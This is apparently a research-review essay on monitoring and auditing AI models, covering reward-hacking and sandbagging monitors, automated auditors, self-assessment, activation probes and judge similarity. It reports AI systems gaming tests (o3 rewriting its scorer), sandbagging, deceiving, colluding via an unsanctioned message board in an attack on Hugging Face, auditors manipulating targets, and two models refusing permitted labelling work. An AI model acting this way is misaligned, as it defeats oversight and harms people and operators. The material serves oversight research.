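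MALT has 103 natural examples of reward hacking. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so its researchers instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in 1,505 runs. They then had another model remove any mention of these instructions from the reasoning. These runs may be easier to recognise than natural sandbagging, and METR warns that its results may overestimate how well monitors work in practice.

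Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR compared the monitors at a false positive rate of 5%, because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

GPT-5 was the best monitor overall. Its AUC for detecting reward hacking was as high as 0.96, compared with between 0.79 and 0.89 for the smaller o4-mini. METR ran GPT-5 without extended reasoning, so this comparison may understate its advantage. Claude models did rather poorly. METR suspects this was because it gave every monitor the same prompt and hadn't adapted it for Claude. A model's general ability is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will monitor with any particular prompt.

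A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because METR has released only part of MALT publicly and the two tests may not have used the same transcripts. Still, much more capable monitors seem to have clearly improved the detection of reward hacking but hardly improved the detection of sandbagging.

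This makes sense if the remaining sandbagging cases leave little evidence in the transcript. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, the monitors caught less of the sandbagging but about as much of the reward hacking. A reward hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's code or actions, whereas deliberate underperformance can look like an honest failure. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar limit in one task, where a stronger monitor caught no more hacks than a weaker one and the models' reasoning rarely mentioned the bias they were exploiting.

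This limit matters less than it seems to for measuring expressed values. A reply that contains no evidence of a value doesn't express it, so a classifier is right to leave out the label. But the limit matters a great deal for inferring which values a model holds.

Small monitors could catch some obvious cases. In one run, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass, and wrote this in its reasoning. Every model Hall and Thompson tried, including GPT-5 nano, recognised this as reward hacking. But monitors missed other cases that people found obvious. METR describes a run in which the agent tampered with the scoring, but o4-mini gave it a suspicion score of 0, wrongly stating that there had been no tampering.

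METR also found that monitors seldom used scores between 0 and 10, though GPT-5 used them more than the others did. With so few intermediate scores, users have almost as little choice of threshold as they would with a judge that answers only yes or no.

The most capable model available may not be usable as a monitor. Hall and Thompson also tried two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. They suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

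MALT doesn't show how detection changes as the agent's ability grows relative to the monitor's, because its examples come from whichever models happened to misbehave. METR has also run experiments designed to test this, in which an agent does its assigned task while secretly pursuing a second one. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the relative strength of the agent and monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected the second task.

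### Telling a monitor what to compare

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found no sign that more capable monitors miss less. It tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on artificial transcripts. The rank correlation between the models' general ability and how far they fell short of the best possible score was 0.15 (p = 0.71).

This is weak evidence that ability doesn't matter. With only nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a fairly strong relation could have gone undetected. The models also came from different developers and differed in much more than ability. Wang and colleagues' comparison of three sizes of the same Qwen model is better evidence about the effect of size.

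Better instructions had a much clearer effect. When Xu added one sentence telling the monitors what to check, the average balanced accuracy of seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8% (guessing would score 50%). In another condition, the monitors also saw a second run of the same request to compare with the one they were judging. They averaged 65.8% without an explicit rule for comparing the two runs and 90.0% with one.

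Instructions that work for one kind of misconduct may not work for another. Xu also tested whether monitors could detect *sycophancy*, in which a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. The monitors again received a second run, this time with the user's opinion reversed. The rule raised the average score only from 80.6% to 83.9%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99% to 89%. Sycophancy is closer to a value than most misconduct, so this result is a reason to test the instructions separately for each value.

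Before paying for a larger value classifier, an auditor could therefore try a more specific prompt. For a reply to the car seller, the prompt could ask whether the buyer would learn about the gearbox if the seller followed the advice, rather than whether the reply expresses honesty. A small model may answer that question well even if it labels honesty poorly. But someone has to write such a question for each value and each kind of conversation, which is hardly feasible for Anthropic's 339 values.

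### One correct flag in 52

Even an excellent monitor can produce mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. If 1,000 out of a million transcripts contain misconduct, a monitor that catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 980 transcripts correctly and 49,950 incorrectly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misconduct | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| No misconduct | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
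| All transcripts | 50,930 | 949,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 980 of the 50,930 flags are correct, or about one in 52.

A larger monitor would help here mainly if it raised fewer false alarms. Catching all 1,000 cases instead of 980 would barely change the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to about one in 11. METR and Hall and Thompson mainly compared monitors at a 5% false positive rate. Comparisons at that rate alone give little indication of which monitor would be best for finding rare cases.

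Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate doesn't need every flag to be right, so if the auditor knows the error rates, the correction formula for labelled shares gives the right answer:

(5.093% − 5%) / (98% − 5%) = 0.1%

In practice, though, the auditor has to measure the error rates, and a small mistake in the false positive rate can ruin this estimate when misconduct is rare. If people had reviewed 1,000 benign transcripts, about as many as in MALT, the margin of error on a 5% false positive rate would be about 1.4 percentage points. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, the estimate could then range from zero to about 1.5%. If it were 10%, the estimate would range from about 8.7% to 11.3%, which is good enough for most purposes.

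So Hall and Thompson's optimism about prevalence is justified for common behaviour but not for rare behaviour, where it would be better to have people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts. In the example, 1,000 flagged transcripts would contain about 19 real cases. Scaling up to all the flags would give an estimate of roughly 980 real cases, with a margin of error of about 430. The auditor would then divide by the true positive rate to allow for missed cases. A modest error in that rate would have little effect on the estimate. If the rate were really 90% instead of 98%, the estimate would be about 8% too low.

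Similarly, a small classifier with carefully measured error rates could give a decent estimate of how often a model expresses a common value like helpfulness. For a rare value like "amorality", it would be useful only for selecting conversations for people to read.

### Analysts that take the agent's side

Monitors can also make mistakes that no benchmark would have led users to expect. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them.

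*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that this model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. The model's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had got approval from the message board, which consisted of the other agents taking part in the attack.

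A capability gap doesn't explain these mistakes. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the models reading the transcripts were about as capable as the agents that produced them. About 5% of the agents were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt also wrote that the analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigators improved the results somewhat by changing their prompts, but they believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

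The remark about perspective is an impression from a hurried investigation, and nobody measured how often the pattern occurred. Wijk and colleagues also can't rule out that the model was misleading them, though they noticed no specific case of it lying. But the pattern is plausible, and if it is real, it would be a serious problem for value labels.

When a text states a value, a measuring model is supposed to take the author's wording into account. If an agent writes that it is sharing its findings because it values cooperation, "cooperation" is a correct label for the stated value. But the agent may also be showing a willingness to deceive, which it has no reason to mention. A measuring model that adopts the agent's perspective will label the cooperation and miss the willingness to deceive. If more capable models are better at giving attractive reasons for what they do, they will benefit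 most from this mistake.

Auditors could test for this by giving the measuring model the same transcript twice, once in full and once with the agent's comments about its motives removed. If the model labels the agent's actions less favourably without the comments, it has been relying on the agent's own account.

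## A small auditor trained to match a larger one

An *automated auditor* is a language model that chooses situations, puts them to the measured model (the *target*) and reports what it finds. A monitor has only the transcript it is given, but an auditor can ask a follow-up question or try a different task when the target's comments put its motives in a good light.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used system of this kind. A person gives the auditor a short *seed instruction*, such as to find out whether the target flatters users. The auditor can write the target's system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), play the user, invent tools and their results, or roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

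An audit can separate values that look alike in a single reply. Suppose a model advises a car seller to tell the buyer about a problem with the gearbox. A classifier may label the reply "honesty", but the advice might only be meant to protect the seller from a lawsuit. An auditor can ask again about a sale in which the seller has no legal duty to disclose anything. If the model now recommends silence, caution explains its advice better than honesty does. A small auditor that asks good questions might therefore reveal more about a model's values than a large classifier that reads one reply.

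An audit can show that a model expresses a value in some situation, but it can't show how often the model does so with ordinary users, because the auditor chose the situations.

### Stated values and actual advice

A simpler way to learn a model's values would be to ask it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares the values models state with those in their advice on 4,941 dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model first said whether good advice should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then advised the user twice, once directly and once after reasoning in four steps. Two GPT-4.1 models labelled the values in the advice.

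The table gives the macro-F1 agreement between stated values and labelled advice on 500 of the dilemmas, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

The match was poor for all four models, and reasoning made it worse for three of them.

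Some of this gap may come from the labels. The judge was instructed to leave out any value it was unsure of, and to include a value only if the recommendation would change without it. The models rated all ten values without these restrictions. Across the dataset, GPT-4o's stated values and its direct advice differed by about 3.4 steps per dilemma, where going from "neutral" to "encourage" is one step. Missing three implied values in each reply could account for most of that difference, and the paper acknowledges that its judge may miss implicit values.

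The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in *Mind the Gap*, once from abstract questions and once from choices in concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many of them did so nearly always, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. An auditor who reports that a model doesn't act on its stated values should therefore check that the result holds when the answer format changes.

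### From single replies to conversations

Values measured in single replies may not last through a longer conversation. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, steered models towards particular values while a simulated user pushed towards the same or opposing ones. Steering that seemed to work early on often faded or reversed within a few turns. When the steering and the user pushed towards opposing values, the model often followed whichever was closer to its original leaning.

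In a LessWrong post, a researcher identified only as Tim tested whether value rankings from single replies predict what happens in Petri conversations. The rankings came from an existing dataset of 43,960 questions, each setting two values against each other. Tim estimated the strength of each value with a Bradley–Terry model, the Plackett–Luce model applied to two items at a time.

For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, so Grok-4 should favour drama more than 99% of the time, leaving aside any slant in a question's wording. For GPT-4.1-mini, the strengths were 1.71 and −0.02, so it should favour drama about 85% of the time.

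A Petri auditor then explored 20 pairs of values with each of four models, four times per pair, and a judge scored how strongly the model showed each value. Within each model, the rankings predicted the higher-scoring value more often than chance, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini. They predicted differences between models only for some pairs of models.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. It used pairs for which the rankings predicted large differences, and models whose rankings had already predicted unseen single replies well. For o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, the rankings correctly predicted only 62% to 64% of unseen replies, so they would probably be of little use in conversation. Tim also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to each model's favourite values, and overall the models refused them as often as the originals. A value ranking may be of little help in predicting behaviour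 for which a model has been trained to follow firm rules.

### Rewarding an auditor

Conducting a conversation that reveals values takes more skill than labelling one, which may put a small model at a disadvantage. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make up for this by training Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line of models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Here the task was to investigate a target model, and in most versions the target's system prompt instructed it to show a hidden behaviour.

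The first two rewards failed. One was based on Petri's score for how concerning a transcript was, with ordinary production models as targets. With this reward, Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressuring the target into a confession. A high score shows that the transcript contains something alarming, but the auditor may have caused it.

The other reward was all or nothing, and it was used with targets that had planted behaviours. Haiku became aggressive and manipulative, and it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established. The reward probably gave a confident guess the same score as a careful investigation if both named the right behaviour.

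Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. Neither investigation could win just because its target was easier or its scenario more dramatic. The judge could also see when one report had evidence for a claim that the other only asserted. Comparison has a similar advantage for value labels, since the models Kim and colleagues tested agreed more when they ranked texts than when they rated them.

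The training also needed targets without a planted behaviour. If every target has one, an auditor is never penalised for reporting one, and it will report them in harmless models too. In the best version, half of the training used benign targets. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models for the same reason when testing Anthropic's procedure. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones.

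### Haiku against Opus

After three passes through the training data, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its false positive calibration, which reflects how well an auditor avoids accusing benign targets, was 99.6. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, although the reward didn't target realism separately.

Rosu and Wang's summary doesn't define the realism scale. It may be the *realism win rate* that *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used for Petri. A judge sees an audit next to a real conversation and picks the one that looks more real, so audits indistinguishable from real use would score 50%. On that scale, the trained Haiku and Opus 4.6 would both be fairly easy to recognise as auditors.

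Haiku's new methods may matter more for measuring values than its score does. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 evaluation transcripts by strategy and found that the best auditor had settled on controlled experiments. Instead of pushing for a confession, it varied the framing and scenario, then compared the target's responses. The gearbox question needs the same approach.

So targeted training can offset a difference in general ability, at least for planted behaviours with a known answer. It's less clear how much of Haiku's 4.7-point lead would remain with a different judge. The summary leaves out the judge's name and whether the model that chose the winners in training also scored the final audits. If it did, Haiku had an advantage over Opus 4.6 because it was trained on that judge's preferences. That can't easily explain the whole lead, because Haiku also improved at auditing a different set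 of targets.

### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supplied those targets, which are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. Several of the behaviours resemble values, including strong concern for animal welfare, a quiet bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation.

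Sheshadri and colleagues had already tested an untrained Haiku 4.5 on these models. Haiku chatted with each target, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It identified the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64.

Many of the failures came from not asking the right question. In one version of the models that opposed AI regulation, Haiku found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that generated many varied prompts and supplied the opening words of each reply, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an agent can't identify something it never observes. Even a perfect value classifier would miss the models' opposition to regulation if the conversations never touched on the subject.

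Misinterpretation also caused some failures. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on. Summaries of Petri audits described this directly, but Haiku mistook it for sycophancy. Value classifiers make the same kind of mistake when they confuse similar values.

Rosu and Wang report that their training carried over to AuditBench, where Haiku worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is good evidence that Haiku learned more than the quirks of its training environment, since the AuditBench behaviours come from fine-tuning rather than a system prompt. But the summary gives no success rates, so it doesn't show whether Haiku still matched Opus 4.6 there.

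AuditBench also provides little evidence about measuring a stronger model. Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024 and is probably less capable than Haiku 4.5. Rosu and Wang don't name the targets of their main tests in their summary, so those may also have been weaker than Haiku.

### Values that nobody planted

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check an auditor's findings against what they planted. Nobody has a known correct answer for how much weight Opus 4.7 gives to candour. Rosu and Wang's summary mentions no test on values that arose from ordinary training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

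Training on benign targets could even make an auditor worse at measuring values. A model with nothing planted still expresses values, and an auditor rewarded for reporting nothing unusual may learn to ignore mild leanings. The differences Anthropic measured between Claude models, a few tenths of a standard deviation, are this mild. An auditor for values would need a different task, such as judging which of two targets expresses a stronger preference for candour.

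The lack of an answer key matters because audits are sensitive to their set-up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with four auditor-target pairs and changed only the material the auditor could consult. When auditors could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, reward hacking scores rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase also appeared when auditors got only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. Giving auditors an example codebase lowered scores in two pairs, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

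Access to the codebase had no consistent effect on scores for sycophancy, the behaviour in that study closest to a value. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, access made high sycophancy scores less likely for DeepSeek V4 Flash and more likely for Grok 4.5. These changes are uncertain because there were only 20 audits of each kind. If they are real, an auditor's comparison of the two models would depend on whether it had the codebase, and nobody could say which result was right.

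### Targets that recognise an audit

A more capable target may detect the test and show the values it predicts the tester wants. Labelling ordinary conversations avoids this problem. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Opus 4.7 audit three Claude models. A copy of each target then tried to distinguish that target's audits from real conversations. Haiku 4.5 picked the audit as the more realistic of the two 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7.

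Whether recognising an audit changes a target's behaviour is less certain. Kissane and colleagues gave a Sonnet 4.5 auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which raised its realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target, also Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often as before. Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits more realistic by having a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's moves. Sonnet 4.6's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 10% to 18% of the scale, while the change for Opus 4.7 was within the margin of error. But the revised audits were also subtler and more gradual, so Sonnet 4.6 may have been reacting to the different requests rather than to the added realism.

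A larger auditor may help a little. Kissane and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than an untrained Haiku 4.5, and Rosu and Wang's training seems to have removed that disadvantage. Yet Opus 4.7 almost never fooled a copy of itself, so a target can still detect an audit by an equally capable model.

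## Using the strong model itself to measure

Developers can also close the capability gap by using the strong model to measure itself. They can ask it to assess each conversation it has just had, or train a very small classifier on its internal activations. Both methods use the strong model's own ability to interpret the text. But the model then supplies part of the evidence about itself, so anything it fails to detect may go unmeasured.

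### Rating a conversation after each reply

Anthropic uses the first method to look for misuse of Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude, roughly, to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also gives the conversation a priority score for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence.

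Having a strong model read transcripts is usually expensive. According to Hall and Thompson, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent roughly $400,000 on model use. Self-assessment costs much less because Claude has already read the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier text in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to process that text again for every new word. A separate judge would have to process all of a 20,000-token conversation, while Claude only has to process the added instruction and write a few dozen tokens. This saving depends on asking straight away, while the cache still exists, so an auditor who came back months later would have to pay for a full reading.

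The assessments should also improve with each new model, because each model rates its own conversations. A fixed small classifier falls further behind whenever the developer releases a more capable model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) argues more generally that detecting misuse is a capability like any other, so more powerful models should be better at it.

That is a reasonable expectation, although the prompt matters too. Claude Fable 5 refused to label METR's transcripts but evidently does label transcripts when given Anthropic's instruction.

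### Agreement with another classifier

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. It must therefore have caught less than 78% of the lower-priority ones (about 73% if, for example, a quarter of the classifier's flags were high-priority). Most expressions of a value are mild, so the rate on lower-priority conversations is probably the better guide to how well self-assessment would detect values.

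The 78% is also a rate of agreement with another classifier, which can make mistakes. Suppose the classifier flags 100 of 10,000 conversations. Self-assessment flags 78 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, which gives the false positive rate of 1%. The table shows how accurate each method would really be under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Harmful conversations | Caught by the classifier | Caught by self-assessment |
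|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The classifier is always right | 100 | 100% | 78% |
| 10 of the classifier's flags are wrong, and it misses 30 cases that self-assessment flags | 120 | 75% | 90% |
| Both methods miss the same 100 additional cases | 200 | 50% | 39% |

In the second row, the 10 wrong flags are among the 22 that self-assessment didn't repeat, so self-assessment is the better method. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which gives some reason to think the classifier does miss things.

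The third row is also plausible. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's misuse classifiers are Claude models, some prompted and some fine-tuned. If the reference classifier was one of these, it may well miss some of the same misuse as Fable 5. Human labels on a random sample of conversations that neither method flagged would help distinguish the three rows, but the sample would have to be large because misuse is rare.

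### Models that rate their own values

Anthropic is looking for misuse, but a developer could easily change the instruction to ask the model which values its reply expressed. This would probably help with implied values, because the model has the whole conversation in its context. A model that advised putting a repair quote on the passenger seat, for example, would also have the question about the warning light.

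The strong model's description of its own values might still be too flattering. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* found that the values models stated poorly matched the values in their advice, though labelling errors may explain part of the mismatch. A model that had told the seller to clear the warning light might describe its reply as helpful and not mention the willingness to deceive.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises a related objection about detecting misuse. Small moderation models understand context poorly, but the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate hasn't influenced them. Asking the main model to review the exchange assumes it can set aside a framing it has just accepted. Measuring values this way has a milder version of the same problem. If a user has spent an hour coaxing a model into agreeing with everything,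 the model may well label its agreement "support" when an outsider would call it flattery. The model that read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack often sided with the agent, and a model assessing itself takes that side from the start.

A developer could test whether being in a conversation influences a model's assessment of it by having the same model label the conversation twice, once as a continuation and once in a new session as somebody else's transcript. Clearly more favourable labels in the continuation would show this influence.

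Comparing models is a bigger problem. When Sonnet 4.6 labelled three Claude models, it at least applied one standard to all of them. If every model rates itself, a difference in standards looks the same as a difference in values. The invented figures below show how often each of two measuring models finds candor in two models' replies.

| Measuring model | Model A's replies | Model B's replies |
|---|---:|---:|
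| Model A | 30% | 20% |
| Model B | 40% | 30% |

Models A and B each label 30% of their own replies as candid. But both label 10 percentage points more of A's replies as candid than of B's. Self-assessment hides this difference because B's standard is looser. A developer who wants to compare models should therefore have each one label the others' replies as well as its own. If the models agree about the difference, it is less likely to come from one model's standard, though they could all be making the same mistake.

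### Reading activations instead of words

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and every layer of the model updates that list. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers. A simple probe gives each of them a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

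probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training sets only 8,193 numbers, compared with about 70 billion in the model.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes in full how to build a deception probe, reproduced from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researchers ran a set of true statements through Llama 3.3 70B, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and recorded the activations after layer 22. They then fitted the probe's weights by logistic regression, penalizing large weights to keep the probe from relying too heavily on quirks of the examples. Finally, they ran the probe on 1,000 ordinary requests and used the scores to set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate.

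The last step is easy to apply to measuring values, but it is less precise than it looks. Only 10 of the 1,000 requests score above the threshold at a false positive rate of 1%, so the true rate on similar requests could be between about 0.4% and 1.6%. The rate could be much higher on a different kind of text.

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, uses an even simpler method to find an internal signal for reward hacking. Goodfire took simple artificial code examples with and without reward hacking, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the honest average from the cheating average to get a direction. A new text gets a high score if its activations lie far along that direction. For example, if the first activation averages 0.9 for cheating and 0.1 for honest work, and the second averages 0.4 for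 both, only the first affects the score.

A probe can be this small because it uses the large model's existing processing of the text. Suppose the text advises someone selling a car to leave the repair quote on the passenger seat. A small text classifier has to infer the reason for that advice itself. If the large model already represents the advice as a way of being honest with the buyer, the probe only has to locate that representation. Strong models can learn from weak labels for much the same reason.

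Probes also need less written evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that recent models have become harder to monitor through their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI found this reasoning substantially less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the reasoning legible. When a model's written reasoning reveals less, a monitor that reads only text loses information, but a probe may not.

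Probes need access to a model's activations, so outside auditors can rarely use them on commercial models. Auditors can use them on models with public weights, but have to train a new probe for each model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tried many layers and sets of instructions for Qwen3 32B before settling on layer 47.

### The act and the topic

Of the traits that researchers have tested with probes, reward hacking and deception are the closest to values. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the test. Its probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' reasoning had missed and worked well beyond the data they were trained on.

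This is encouraging for measuring values, since the training examples were short pieces of code and the runs were long and varied. But the high rates make a probe's precision hard to judge. When 96% of runs involve hacking, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. Only 40 of 1,000 such runs would be honest, which is too few to measure a false positive rate well. A rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Goodfire also appears to define hacking broadly. Its examples include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as copying solutions from memory.

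To check that the signal represented a real concept, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast in general. Another was about a program that cheated at turning aerial images into maps by hiding information it would need later. These texts are good evidence that the model has a concept of gaming a measure, but they only describe cheating, so the signal evidently responds to the topic as well as to the act.

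A probe for honesty could have the same weakness. It might give a high score to a reply that summarises a debate about honesty, or to one that says the user cares about honesty and then suggests a way around it. An auditor can reduce this problem by including such replies in the training set, labelled "absent", and testing the probe on others like them. This again requires human labels, so someone still has to decide what counts as expressing a value.

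A single probe may also miss some ways of expressing a value. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, defines separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and matches the activations to the relevant part of the agent's report. It also cites earlier findings that lie detectors perform differently depending on the setting and the type of lie. A developer might likewise need separate probes for replies that express honesty explicitly and replies that only imply it, or at least a separate error rate for each.

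*AgentDecept* also repeats a warning against treating a probe score as direct access to a model's beliefs. A probe reads the model's internal state, but a high score for cruelty shows only that the activations resemble those from the examples labelled cruel. The model may not hold cruel values, since it also has to represent cruelty to write a villain's speech.

The most useful test would compare a probe with a text judge on the same replies. *Caught in the Act* (2025) has a suitable design: it trained deception probes on six Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and used a prompted judge as the baseline. The judge received only a question and the model's argument, and returned a label, a score and an explanation. To study values, researchers could add human labels for blunt, hedged and implied expressions of them. If the probe's advantage were largest on implied expressions, that would be good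 evidence that the probe draws on understanding the judge lacks.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A second measuring model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the replies that express honesty. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of those replies, so comparing their labels reveals most of the misses. If they miss the same replies, the comparison reveals none of them, and the models' perfect agreement can be mistaken for evidence that their labels are correct.

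Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA. Simple agreement between two models is misleading, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. CAPA therefore compares their agreement with what one would expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

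Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 questions and choose the same wrong option on one or two more, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they are instead both right on 70 and choose the same wrong option on another 10, their observed agreement is 80%, and CAPA is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

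The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which avoids exaggerating small differences. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ but their probabilities are almost identical.

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models questions from MMLU-Pro, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judges then decided whether the free-text answers were correct, relying only on their own knowledge. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model that wrote the answers averaged 0.84.

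This could change the order of two models. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Some of the overall correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the remaining correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for each. The effect of similarity was generally stronger for smaller judges, so this study gives no reason to prefer a small classifier to a large judge from the same family.

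A likely explanation is that judges approve wrong answers they would have given themselves. If so, the effect could also apply to values wherever labelling depends on judgment. A model that treats silence about a gearbox as acceptable might also fail to label another model's silence as dishonest. The study doesn't test this, because CAPA, as Goel and colleagues used it, requires questions with correct answers. For values, a researcher could calculate a similar measure from the replies on which two measuring models differ from human labels in the same direction.

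Choosing a judge from another company might not be enough, because Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This may only be because the questions strong models still get wrong have a particularly tempting wrong answer, but two strong models from competing developers may still provide less of a second opinion than their separate origins suggest. An older or smaller classifier could be useful alongside a strong judge because it makes different mistakes, even if it makes more of them.

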